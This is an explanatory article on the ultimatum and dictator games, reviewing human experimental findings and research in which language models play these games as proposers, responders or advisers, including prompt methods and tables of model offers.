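# Measuring the fairness preferences of language models with bargaining games

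## The bargaining games and what they measure in people

Bargaining games are laboratory experiments in which people divide a sum of money under simple rules. Economists use them to infer from people's choices how much they care about fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can veto it. The dictator game is the same except that the other player has no veto. Since 2022, researchers have also had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games, partly because people have begun to let such programs make decisions for them. Most of that research compares the models with human players.

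### The ultimatum game

The proposer offers the responder part of a sum of money, say $3 out of $10, and would keep the remaining $7. If the responder accepts, each gets the amount proposed. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. The players usually do not know each other's identity. The offer share is the percentage of the sum that the proposer offers, here 30%, and the responder's minimum acceptable share is the smallest percentage she would accept.

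Economists derive the standard prediction by backward induction, solving the last move first. Suppose both players care only about their own money and offers come in whole dollars. A responder offered $1 must choose between $1 and nothing, so she accepts, and she accepts any larger offer for the same reason. If she is offered nothing, she gains nothing either way. A proposer who foresees this offers at most $1 and keeps at least $9. If offers can go down to a cent, he keeps $9.99.

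Other outcomes are also equilibria in the weaker sense that neither player gains by changing plans alone. If the responder plans to refuse anything under $5, the proposer's best reply is to offer $5, and the responder never has to carry out her threat. Güth and Kocher (2013) show in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that any division of the sum can be an equilibrium outcome in this way. Backward induction removes these equilibria because the threat is not credible, since refusing an offer of $1 would cost the responder a dollar. Güth and Kocher therefore consider equal offers easier to reconcile with game theory than rejections. A responder who refuses $2 gives up her own $2 and costs the proposer $8, so neither self-interest nor a wish for the largest total can explain her choice.

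People sometimes refuse offers in the ultimatum game. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the original experiment, published in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Seven of the 21 proposers offered half, the most common choice, and the mean offer was 37% of the sum, according to the economist Armin Falk's lecture notes, *Bargaining experiments*. When experienced players played a week later, the mean fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

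The average offer was a little higher in later experiments. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4%, with responders rejecting 16.2% of offers. Tisserand, in *Ultimatum game*, found a weighted average of 42.3% from 97 observations. Half remains the most common offer. Behavior varies widely between societies, but proposers behave as backward induction predicts in almost none of them.

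Responders nearly always accept offers of 40% to 50%. Acceptance rates drop as offers shrink and, in Güth and Kocher's survey, quickly approach zero below 20%. Confusion is a poor explanation for these rejections, because in one experiment in the survey, people who played 100 rounds against a changing set of strangers quickly settled on offering and demanding equal shares.

Very low offers are rare, so it is hard to observe how people respond to them. Experimenters therefore often ask each responder to name her minimum acceptable share before she sees an offer. This procedure is efficient, but it seems to change the behavior it measures. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders who had to commit in advance were less willing to accept, and that proposers offered more.

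How often people split the money equally also depends partly on where it comes from. In the usual experiment, neither player has earned it. When Güth and a colleague auctioned the two roles, equal splits almost disappeared and offers moved towards a third of the sum. Proposers had paid about twice as much for their role as responders had, so offering a third divided the money in proportion to what each had paid. Even a precisely measured offer share therefore reflects what people consider fair for a particular sum obtained in a particular way.

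### The dictator game

A proposer in the ultimatum game may make a generous offer because he wants the other player to have a decent share or because he wants to avoid a rejection. You can't tell which from the size of the offer alone. Güth and Kocher report that, given how often real responders reject offers, a proposer earns most by offering between 40% and 50% of the money, so an entirely selfish proposer who understood his opponents would also make an offer in that range.

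In the dictator game, the proposer divides the $10 and the recipient cannot reject the split, as she could in the ultimatum game. A proposer who cares only about money keeps everything, and he doesn't need backward induction to work this out because nobody moves after him. If he gives anything, it cannot be to avoid rejection. Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton compared the two games in 1994 to test what they called the fairness hypothesis. If fairness alone drove offers, people should offer the same in both games, but they offered significantly less in the dictator game.

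Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues (2021), in *Social preferences across different populations*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, with 96 observations of the ultimatum game and 144 of the dictator game. In the working-paper version, the mean offer is 41.5% of the sum in the ultimatum game and 25.3% in the dictator game. After a correction for publication bias (some results get published more easily than others), the figures are 42.6% and 30.6%. On a sum of $10, the average proposer gives about $4.20 when the responder can reject the offer and between $2.50 and $3.10 when the responder can't. Fear of rejection therefore explains a good part of the average ultimatum offer, but less than half.

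That estimate is rougher than it looks, because giving in the dictator game depends heavily on the set-up. Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, concluded from their review that ultimatum game results hold up well when stakes and nationalities change, but dictator game results are sensitive to many details of design. In an experiment by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, not even the experimenter could see who gave what, and about 70% of dictators gave nothing. The pooled data do not show a reliable effect of such secrecy, so that result may owe more to the particular experiment. There is better support for the effect of letting dictators take money. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed the experiments that Engel (2011) pooled in *Dictator games* and found that people give less when they can also take money from the recipient. Someone who gives $2 when taking is not allowed may therefore be trying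 to avoid the least generous option available.

Güth and Kocher raise a different problem with the dictator game, which removes both the recipient's veto and her ability to show disapproval. They would prefer to compare the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which the recipient may refuse her share but the proposer keeps his regardless. Falk reports that when Bolton and Zwick ran the impunity game in 1995, every proposer was making the minimal offer that theory predicts by the last five rounds. Disapproval without a penalty did not keep offers above the minimum, which suggests that repeated play may reduce much of the generosity found in one-off dictator games.

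### Why people reject

Researchers explain rejection in several ways, which imply different things about the person who refuses. The best-known explanation is inequity aversion, a willingness to give up money to reduce the gap between one's own payoff and another's. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to close a gap of $6. Because this explanation depends only on the final amounts, it is easy to express as a formula, as Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt did in 1999.

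In Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory, people respond to each other's intentions. They reward kindness and punish unkindness, so a responder refuses $2 because the proposer could have offered more and chose not to.

An experiment can separate these two accounts by choosing the offer at random. If a random draw gives the responder $2 and the other player $8, the gap is as wide as before, but nobody has treated her badly. Someone who minds only the gap should still refuse. Camerer and Thaler report that responders reject stingy offers only when they know the proposer chose them, not when the offers were picked at random. This is strong evidence against the theory that only outcomes matter.

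Falk cites similar evidence from another game, in which two players contribute in turn to a shared good and only the larger contribution counts. If the first player contributes nothing, the second does best by bearing the whole cost, which leaves the first with 3.70 and the second with 0.42. The second player could also contribute nothing and leave both with zero, much as a responder can by rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game. With experience, players still settle on the unequal outcome. Falk again suggests that intentions explain the result, though the experiment did not test this directly.

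A person may also refuse a low offer on moral grounds, because she thinks that nobody should accept such treatment. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models a version of this idea mathematically. The people in the model care about how their payoff compares with the other player's, and they also ask themselves what would happen if everyone behaved as they do. This moral question does not produce rejections by itself, because somebody who demands more as a responder than she offers as a proposer would end up with nothing if everyone copied her. A responder in the model refuses a positive offer only if she has some spite, meaning that she puts a negative weight on the payoff of a person who is ahead of her. When that spite is slight, stronger moral concern makes her both offer more and demand more.

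In this model, spite is mathematically the same as disliking being behind. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated these traits from another team's experimental data and predicted how the same kinds of people would play. They predicted that two types would reject offers: people who give nothing in the dictator game and people who give a substantial share. The predicted minimum acceptable shares were lower than those in earlier experiments, so they treat the exercise as qualitative, but researchers had already documented both types among real players in 2014. A high minimum acceptable share is therefore weak evidence that someone cares about fairness unless we also know what they give in the dictator game, where they have all the power.

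Anger probably plays some part as well. Güth and Kocher cite an experiment in which making responders wait before deciding reduced rejections of unfair offers. None of the theories above obviously explains this effect, since the delay changes neither the money nor the proposer's intentions.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, for instance that she values equality or would share a windfall evenly. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices. Economists generally trust choices more, especially when real money depends on them. Claiming to be fair on a questionnaire is free and flattering, but in a paid dictator game, a player who gives away five dollars takes home five dollars less.

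When Forsythe and colleagues had people play for real money, offers were much closer to zero in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, and zero was the most common choice in the dictator game. Falk reports that this difference did not appear when the experimenters only asked people what they would do. Anyone relying on the hypothetical answers would have concluded that proposers are simply fair and that the veto makes no difference.

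Hypothetical answers can also understate people's kindness. In Lisa Cameron's ultimatum experiment in Indonesia, unpaid proposers were less generous than paid ones, and unpaid responders rejected offers more often. The direction of the error is hard to predict, so no simple correction will remove it. Oosterbeek and colleagues and Cochard and colleagues both left unpaid experiments out of their averages.

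The amount of money seems to matter much less than whether it is real. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that the share offered falls by less than six percentage points when the sum rises from the smallest in their data to the largest, which is about a sixth of a country's yearly income per head.

Even when people play for real money, an ultimatum offer depends on the proposer's guess about what the responder will accept as well as on his own preferences, which is why economists also use the dictator game. A language model that "keeps" $9 has no use for the money and normally receives none. Its choices look like revealed preferences, but without a real payoff they resemble the hypothetical answers that economists leave out.

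### Some terms for language models

A language model produces text one fragment, or token, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The prompt is the text that a user gives the model, such as the rules of a game. One prompt in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) began with "You have $10 to distribute between yourself and a person". A system prompt is a standing instruction that whoever runs the model places before the conversation. The paper's system prompt set a format for the answer, which had to include a reason and the amounts to keep and to give.

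Sampling temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. Near zero, the model almost always chooses the most probable token. At higher temperatures it chooses less probable tokens more often, so the same prompt may produce an offer of $5 on one run and $4 on the next.

Training on human feedback usually comes after a model has learned to predict text. People compare or rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it to give more answers like the ones people preferred. This makes the model a more helpful assistant, but Araujo and Uhlig suspect it is also why some models offer more than half of the sum when they bargain.

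## How a bargaining game is put to a language model

A trial with a language model is a short exchange of text. The researcher describes the game, tells the model which player it is and asks for a decision in a fixed format. A program then extracts the number from the reply. The details vary between research teams. Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum experiments are a good example because the two researchers published their prompts in full.

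### One trial, step by step

One of Araujo and Uhlig's proposer prompts opens with "You have $10", gives the rules in one sentence and ends with "How much do you propose and why?" The prompt does not name the game, and they kept the wording plain to avoid steering the model.

The system prompt requires a reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, with the reason first and then the two amounts. Because a model writes one token at a time, the reason can influence the offer that follows it. The amounts must add up to the total. If the model offers $4 out of $10, the program records an offer share of 40%.

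Some researchers avoid a fixed format. In most of the experiments in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), models answered in plain text because a required format might bias comparisons between models that support it and models that don't. A program extracted the simple answers, and another language model, GPT-4o, interpreted the complicated ones. If GPT-4o misreads an answer, the error ends up in the data.

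Araujo and Uhlig cleared the model's context before every repetition, so it had no record of its earlier answers. They used four sums, from $10 to $10,000, and four pairings of human and AI players, which makes 16 versions of the proposer's task. They first ran each version 100 times per model, but later settled on 50 because the answers varied so little.

Giving one model the same prompt fifty times shows how much its answer varies through random sampling, whereas asking fifty people shows how much people differ from one another. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o 100 times for the smallest part of $100 it would accept. It answered $1 every time, so another thousand repetitions would have added almost nothing.

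Temperature could also affect the spread. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments and found that most of those using GPT models set the temperature to 0 or 1. Two tested several values and found no significant differences. Wang and colleagues recommend using each provider's default, but the defaults in their own experiments ranged from 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1 for GPT-4o. Araujo and Uhlig do not state the temperature they used.

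Finally, the researcher discards invalid answers. Araujo and Uhlig dropped replies that were incomplete or whose amounts did not add up. They also capped replies at 200 tokens (2,000 for DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning at length), so a long answer could be cut off and lost. This left 1,400 usable responder answers from Google's Gemma and 597 from the smaller of two Llama models from Meta, but they do not say how many they discarded. Discarding answers is harmless if the failures are random, but it skews the average if a model fails mostly when the offer is unfair or the opponent is human. Wang and colleagues think every study should report the proportion of invalid answers, but only four of the 12 experiments they reviewed did.

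### "You have $10" and "I have $10"

Araujo and Uhlig also wrote prompts in which the money belongs to the user. The user asks for help "with an economic problem", then says "I have $10 to distribute between myself and someone else", and finally asks "How much should I propose and why?"

When the prompt begins "You have $10", the model is the player, and its offer is the closest thing available to a choice of its own. If the user has the $10 instead, the model advises on the user's behalf, so its answer depends on what it assumes the user wants. A model could offer half of "its own" money and advise a user to keep nearly everything without contradicting itself, much as a generous lawyer may bargain hard for a client.

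For some models the two kinds of prompt produced very different offers. This difference may not be due entirely to whose money it was, because the prompts differ in other ways too. Only the request for advice mentions an economic problem, which might push a model towards the textbook answer.

### Questioning a responder

The method was first used to simulate responders. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), which first circulated in 2022, used models to simulate named people. In one prompt, Mr. Wagner has been given $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The prompt ends with "Ms. Huang decides to", and the model has to continue with "accept" or "reject".

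Aher and colleagues read the probability of each word directly from the model, so they did not need to draw thousands of continuations. Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 60%, "reject" 30% and all other continuations 10%. The validity rate, their term for the total probability of the valid answers, is 90%, and the acceptance rate is 60/90, or 67%. They revised a prompt until its validity rate was close to 100% and only then tested their hypothesis, which kept them from choosing whichever wording gave the result they wanted. For the largest model in this experiment, the validity rate was 99.5%.

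One experiment had five language models simulate responses to every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, using 10,000 pairs of names. The largest model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, nearly always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much as people do. The size of the offer had little effect on the four smaller models. Two accepted almost everything, one rejected almost everything, and the fourth accepted $0 about 60% of the time. Text-davinci-002's responses also varied with the names. Simulated men accepted $2 from women about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from men about 20% of the time.

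A single offer can't show whether the amount affects a model's answer, so it is better to test the whole range. If Aher and colleagues had tested only an even split, the two small models that accepted everything would have looked just like text-davinci-002. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) tested the whole range by having GPT-4 complete the words "Jerry decides to" ten times for each offer from $0 to $10. When GPT-4 was told only to impersonate a human called Jerry, a responder trained on its answers rejected offers below 20%.

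Letting a model play against itself may not produce a full range of offers. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, needed to know how responders treated offers between 30 and 40 points out of 100, but when each model also made the offers, seven of nine models never faced one in that range. Bin Tareaf then switched to a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points and ran 20 games at each.

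Araujo and Uhlig asked for a minimum acceptable share outright, with the question "What is the lowest share of the amount that you would accept and why?" This takes fewer queries than testing a range of offers, but the model may not have a threshold. A model that accepts 60% of offers regardless of their size can still name a number, and its answer wouldn't reveal the problem. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people behave differently when they must commit in advance, so a model's stated minimum may also differ from its response to an actual offer.

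A researcher who tests a range of offers should probably put each one in a separate prompt. When Wang and colleagues put 25 budget decisions in a single prompt, two small models made much less consistent choices, though the choices of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed.

### Nobody pays the model

Since a model can't be paid, a researcher can vary only what the prompt says about payment. Of the 12 experiments Wang and colleagues reviewed, four described a hypothetical payment in every task, six in none, and two in some. In their own tests, describing a payment didn't substantially change how consistently four models divided a budget. They suspect it matters little in general, because a model has no private interest that would lead it to misreport its preferences.

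That test does not settle the matter for fairness, because it measured whether a model's choices were consistent, and a model can be perfectly consistent while giving away money it never had. Relabelling the reward does not help much either. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) changed "points" to "cents" in one game to give models an incentive to play well, but a model receives neither.

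A better check is to change the stated payoffs and see whether the model's choices change. Bin Tareaf altered the ultimatum game so that a responder who refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, still accepted every offer, even 10 points. Its high acceptance rate in the ordinary game therefore isn't evidence of how it weighs money against fairness. If a model's choices do change, it has at least used the payoffs in its answer, although this doesn't show that it wants them.

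### The model may have read the experiment

Models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of the ultimatum game, which is decades old. A model might offer 40% only because that data includes reports that people do. To avoid this problem, Aher and colleagues wrote new versions of their three other experiments. They did not disguise the ultimatum game, so the human-like responses of text-davinci-002 may be partly recall.

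Coletta and colleagues use models as stand-ins for people and argue that memorising published experiments is not a limitation for this purpose, since it makes the imitation more faithful. But memorisation is a serious problem for someone who wants to know a model's own preferences, because the model's answers may reflect those experiments instead.

The simplest check is to disguise the game by changing the story and the names of the moves while keeping the payoffs. The mentalization study, for example, used the letters J, Q and Z for the moves in rock-paper-scissors. A model may still recognise a disguised game, so Bin Tareaf also asked models outside the game whether they recognised it. Their answers did not predict how they played, so a model's ability to name an experiment is poor evidence that it is copying the experiment's results.

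Bin Tareaf's payoff change goes further by making the remembered answer wrong. Human responders conventionally start accepting at around 30 points out of 100. If refusing earns 40 points, a responder who cares only about points should also reject offers of 33 and 37. Of 12 models, only R1-Distill, the one trained to reason at length, did this, rejecting offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepting 40 or more. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. In the altered game it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33, which is 7 points fewer than refusing would have earned. Bin Tareaf interprets this cutoff as a memorised human threshold.

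If refusal still leaves the proposer with nothing, a mildly generous responder might well accept 33, giving up 7 points so that the proposer can have 67. The test counts this as a failure to follow the payoffs. Generosity is a harder explanation to apply to Qwen2.5-14B, because its threshold fell from 33 to 10 when refusing became more profitable. All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results may not carry over to the leading commercial models.

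Araujo and Uhlig checked the models' stated reasons for signs of copying and concluded that copying played little or no part. This is weaker evidence than a test that changes the payoffs, because a model can reproduce a familiar result without mentioning its source.

### The model may misread the rules

A mistake about the rules or the arithmetic can look like a preference. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked for such mistakes with a version of the dictator game that has a right answer. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, they told a model which goal to pursue, such as equality or the other player's income, and had it choose between two divisions of money. They tested each goal in 30 trials.

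Versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all chose correctly every time when told to favour equality or their own income. When told to maximise the other player's income, GPT-4 was right in all 30 trials, GPT-3.5 in 24 and GPT-3 in one. In one case, the written answers showed that GPT-3 had mixed up the numbers and GPT-3.5 had assumed that the largest joint income also gave the other player the most. These models are long superseded, but the pattern matters for later work because the errors were concentrated in unusual goals and so would not average out over many repetitions. Anyone who saw only GPT-3's choices might have called it selfish.

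Laboratories routinely ask human participants comprehension questions before a game. Wang and colleagues did the same with models in their budget tasks, but almost none of the experiments they reviewed had done so. They also recommend worked examples, especially for complex games. These carry some risk, because a model could take the numbers in an example as a hint about what is normal. One of their responder prompts, for instance, illustrates the payoffs with a split of $60 and $40.

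Reading a model's reasons can also reveal misunderstandings. Araujo and Uhlig found models that called the ultimatum game "zero-sum", which is wrong because a rejection destroys the whole sum. Others recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although they would play only once. Araujo and Uhlig also object to the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium that does not require threats to be credible. That claim is easier to defend, since Güth and Kocher showed that any division can be such an equilibrium.

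The reasons can also show that a model understood the rules but misjudged the opponent. Mistral, a small French model, advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI responder to make acceptance more likely. This advice took the responder's veto into account but greatly overestimated the share needed to avoid it. Still, the stated reason may not be what produced the offer. Many models kept citing fairness even as their offers moved away from an equal split when the sum or the opponent changed.

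## What models offer and what they accept

Language models vary widely in how much they offer. In the ultimatum game, the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested made average offers ranging from 7.5% to 67.9% of the sum. Human proposers offer a little over 40% on average.

| Model | Released | Mean offer share | Mean minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
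| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | December 2024 | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | December 2023 | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | September 2024 | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The first version of Araujo and Uhlig's paper dates from January 2026, when GPT-5 mini was five months old and Mistral was two years old.

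Each average covers all 16 combinations of sum and players. Fifty repetitions of each combination would give at most 800 offers per model, but only GPT-5 mini, with 779, is within that limit. The other models have between 1,200 and 1,600 offers, presumably because they were tested in the earlier phase with 100 repetitions.

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns. In "Spock Mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, proposers keep nearly everything and responders accept almost any amount. In "Human Mode", proposers offer a nearly equal split and responders refuse low offers. In "Altruistic Mode", the model gives away much more than half.

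One model can show all three patterns, so they describe individual answers better than they describe models. The larger Llama's average offer of 44.1% is the closest of the six to the human figure, but its offers vary widely. In a regression that separates the effects of the sum and the two players, it offers about 92% of $10 when it plays for itself against another AI, and recommends offering about 20% when it advises a user playing against an AI.

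"Altruistic" may also be the wrong word for the generous offers. In their written reasons, the models mostly justified larger offers as a way to reduce the risk of rejection, sometimes citing uncertainty about what the responder needed or would accept. In the revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig themselves conclude that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". GPT-5 mini dealt with the same risk by assuming that a rational responder accepts anything, and concluded in one answer that "offering 1% maximizes our return".

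### Who is playing

DeepSeek's offers vary widely with who is playing. In Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression, at every sum, it offers a human responder about half, whether it plays for itself or advises a user, and it advises a user to offer an AI 10%. The sum affects its offer only when it plays for itself against another AI, where the offer falls from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000.

The sum and the players' identities together account for 94% of the variation in DeepSeek's offers and 84% to 89% for Gemma and the two Llamas. They account for only 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral.

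Four of the six models offered more to a human than to an AI. The difference was 27 percentage points for DeepSeek, 13 for the smaller Llama and about 7 each for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. Gemma offered humans 24 points less than AIs, and the larger Llama's offers to the two did not clearly differ. Four models offered less when advising a user than when playing for themselves. The drop was 5 to 13 points for DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Llama, and 72 points for the larger Llama.

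People distinguish less consistently between human and artificial opponents, and their behavior can depend on both who decides and who benefits. In an ultimatum experiment reported in *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes and Hanaki, 2024), people generally treated both kinds of opponent alike, but were more willing to give up money when a human would receive the algorithm's earnings. In a large online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decisions.

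Araujo and Uhlig name the opponent in their prompts but do not say whether anybody benefits from an AI's share. A model concerned only with fairness might offer an AI just 10% because it assumes that an AI has no use for money, and a purely selfish model might make the same offer because it expects an AI to accept less.

### What models accept

The minimum acceptable shares in the table range from 0.2% for GPT-5 mini to 46.7% for Mistral. On average, all six models set a lower minimum as responders than the share they offered as proposers.

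These averages also hide large differences between pairings. The smaller Llama asked for at least half, except when it played for itself against another AI, where it asked for about 14%. The larger Llama asked for less than 8% in three of the four pairings. When it played for itself against an AI, its minimum, as estimated by the regression, rose from 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000.

People do the opposite, becoming less likely to reject a low share as the sum grows. Refusing 20% of $10 costs them $2, while refusing 20% of $10,000 costs them $2,000. DeepSeek and Gemma, like people, lowered the minimum share they would accept, by about 6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the sum. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) describes a similar tendency in models responding to actual offers. They would sometimes accept a large sum immediately even if the split was unfair.

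Mistral's stated minimum of 46.7% doesn't establish that it would turn down an actual offer of 40%. Three of Bin Tareaf's twelve models showed no threshold when they faced actual offers.

### Does politeness cost models money?

Araujo and Uhlig argued in the first version of their paper that models "leave money on the table" when proposing. They took this as a sign that training had made the models too polite, especially towards people. This argument depends on how they measured the models' losses.

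Suppose a responder accepts any share of at least *t*, and the proposer offers a share *s*. The most the proposer could have kept is 1 − *t*. If the responder accepts the offer, the proposer keeps 1 − *s* and forgoes

(*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

of the best possible payoff. If *s* is below *t*, the responder refuses and the proposer forgoes all of it. For human responders, Araujo and Uhlig set *t* at 25%. For AI responders, they used the same model's average stated minimum in that situation.

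With $10 and a human responder, the best possible payoff is $7.50. A proposer who offers $5 forgoes a third of that, and one who offers $9 forgoes 87%. Offering $2.40, ten cents too little, forgoes all of it because the responder rejects the offer. The measure therefore doesn't show whether a proposer lost money through politeness or greed.

Playing for itself with $10, GPT-5 mini offered AIs about 7% and people about 18%. Despite its higher offers to people, its estimated loss was 60% against them and 8% against AIs. Many of its offers to people were still below the 25% that the calculation requires, and raising them would have reduced the loss.

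Models' advice to users shows the same pattern. Gemma told users to offer other people only about 3% on average, and its estimated loss was 100%. DeepSeek advised users to offer an AI 10%, and its estimated loss was also 100% because its own stated minimum as a responder was higher. GPT-5 mini advised users to offer an AI about 1% on average. Its own stated minimum was also about 1%, but its estimated loss was 96%, nearly all of it from offers just below the minimum.

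Some losses come from generosity. The larger Llama gave almost everything to an AI opponent when it played for itself, and lost 96%. The smaller Llama gave people about 80% and lost 77%. It's fair to call the two Llamas too generous when they play for themselves, and Mistral too generous in its offers to people, but excessive generosity doesn't explain the largest losses of the other three models.

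The calculation also applies a fixed acceptance threshold of 25% to all humans, although real people's thresholds vary. It scores an offer of 45% as a loss of 27%, yet that offer is within the range that Güth and Kocher found most profitable against real responders. Araujo and Uhlig's revised abstract no longer includes the claim about forgone payoffs.

### The same models without a veto

Araujo and Uhlig did not run the dictator game, which could have shown whether models made generous offers to avoid rejection. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models as proposers in both games, with 150 answers in each condition.

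Polachek and colleagues adapted the instructions from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, in which 458 proposers in villages in Northeast India divided sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees for the models.

Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how responders treated low offers, so they urged proposers in the instructions to offer as little as possible. The proposers offered 19% on average, less than half the usual figure. A model that offers more than they did is therefore not necessarily more generous than people usually are. Every prompt also began with an instruction to respond as if human, so the model's answers may be guesses about how people behave rather than the choices it would make by default.

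The table below gives the average share for the four stakes up to 20,000 rupees.

| Model, as labelled by Polachek and colleagues | Version date | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | August 2025 (API name: GPT-5) | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 15% | 28% |
| Opus 4.1 | November 2025 (API name: Opus 4.5) | 4% | 20% |
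| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 49% | 23% |
| Kimi K1.5 | January 2025 | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 8% | 2% |

Polachek and colleagues give two models labels that don't match the names they used to request them from the providers. Their "GPT-5.1" appears to be GPT-5, and their "Opus 4.1" appears to be Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

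The first five models in the table offered more when the other player had a veto, except GPT-3.5 Turbo at the highest stake. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as strategic reasoning and conclude that the other five models failed to distinguish between the games. Age does not explain the division, because the first five include GPT-3.5 Turbo but not the much newer Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-4's choices are particularly hard to explain as a preference. It gave away 49% when it could have kept everything, but offered only 23% when the other player could refuse. Someone willing to give half has no reason to offer less when a low offer might be rejected.

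The prompts may explain part of this result. The ultimatum prompt includes a long argument that a responder interested in money will accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the minimum. The dictator game has no responder, and its prompt includes a shorter version of the same advice. GPT-4 may have followed the advice more closely in the ultimatum game because the argument for it was longer. Its low ultimatum offers are therefore poor evidence of strategic reasoning, but they don't prove that it overlooked the responder's veto.

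A model that passes the test may still be relying on what it has read. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as a dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, though it often offered more. Polachek and colleagues print two examples of the reasoning it wrote before answering. In both, it considered offering one rupee out of 20, recalled that real people often reject offers below 20%, and settled on 5 rupees. It took rejection into account, but based the likely rejection rate on published experiments.

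Changing the order of play is one way to test for this kind of recall. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* reports a version with a third turn, in which the second player makes the last offer and the first player accepts or rejects it. A player who reasons backward from the end would see that the roles have been reversed. GPT-4, released in 2023, played the usual game much as theory predicts but did not fully carry the strategy over to the longer one. Models sometimes named the ultimatum game in their written reasoning.

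### Larger sums

In Andersen and colleagues' experiment, the average offer from human proposers fell from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000.

Models respond differently to larger sums. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiments, each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the average offer by 13 percentage points for the smaller Llama, 9 for the larger one and about 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed, and Gemma's rose by 6 points. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models generally come closer to the theoretical prediction as the sum grows.

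Gemma's average combines two opposite trends. When Gemma played for itself against an AI, its offer fell from about 50% of $10 to 5% of $10,000. When it advised a user against an AI, its fitted offer rose from about zero to 86% as the amount of money increased. The fitted values are approximate, but the directions of the trends are clear.

Polachek and colleagues found that the share offered fell steadily as the sum grew in only one of their ten models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose offers were tiny to begin with. The model labelled Opus 4.1 offered 37% of 200 rupees but 8% of 2,000. Kimi K1.5 offered 19% of 2,000 rupees and no more than 5% of any other sum. These jumps are hard to explain by any attitude to money or fairness, and a researcher who tested a single sum could easily have misclassified either model. Polachek and colleagues suspect that some models lack a strong sense of how the size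 of a stake should affect behavior.

GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 each lowered their offers by about 15 percentage points when told that they already had 493 rupees, although initial wealth made no significant difference to the human proposers' offers. An extra reminder to respond as a human, placed just before the end of the prompt, raised Kimi K1.5's offers by 30 points and those of the model labelled Opus 4.1 by 21. The same reminder lowered Sonnet 4.5's offers by 7 points, to exactly 30% every time.

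### Comparing whole distributions

A model's average answer could match the human average even if its answers don't vary the way people's do. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the full range of answers from four models with human data. The models were GPT-4o (November 2024), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) and Qwen2.5 7B (September 2024), which newer models have since replaced.

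GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, only Qwen offered more than human proposers. Every model except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than people would. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 out of $100 every time in the dictator game but would accept $1 as a responder, as if it disliked having more than the other player but did not mind having less.

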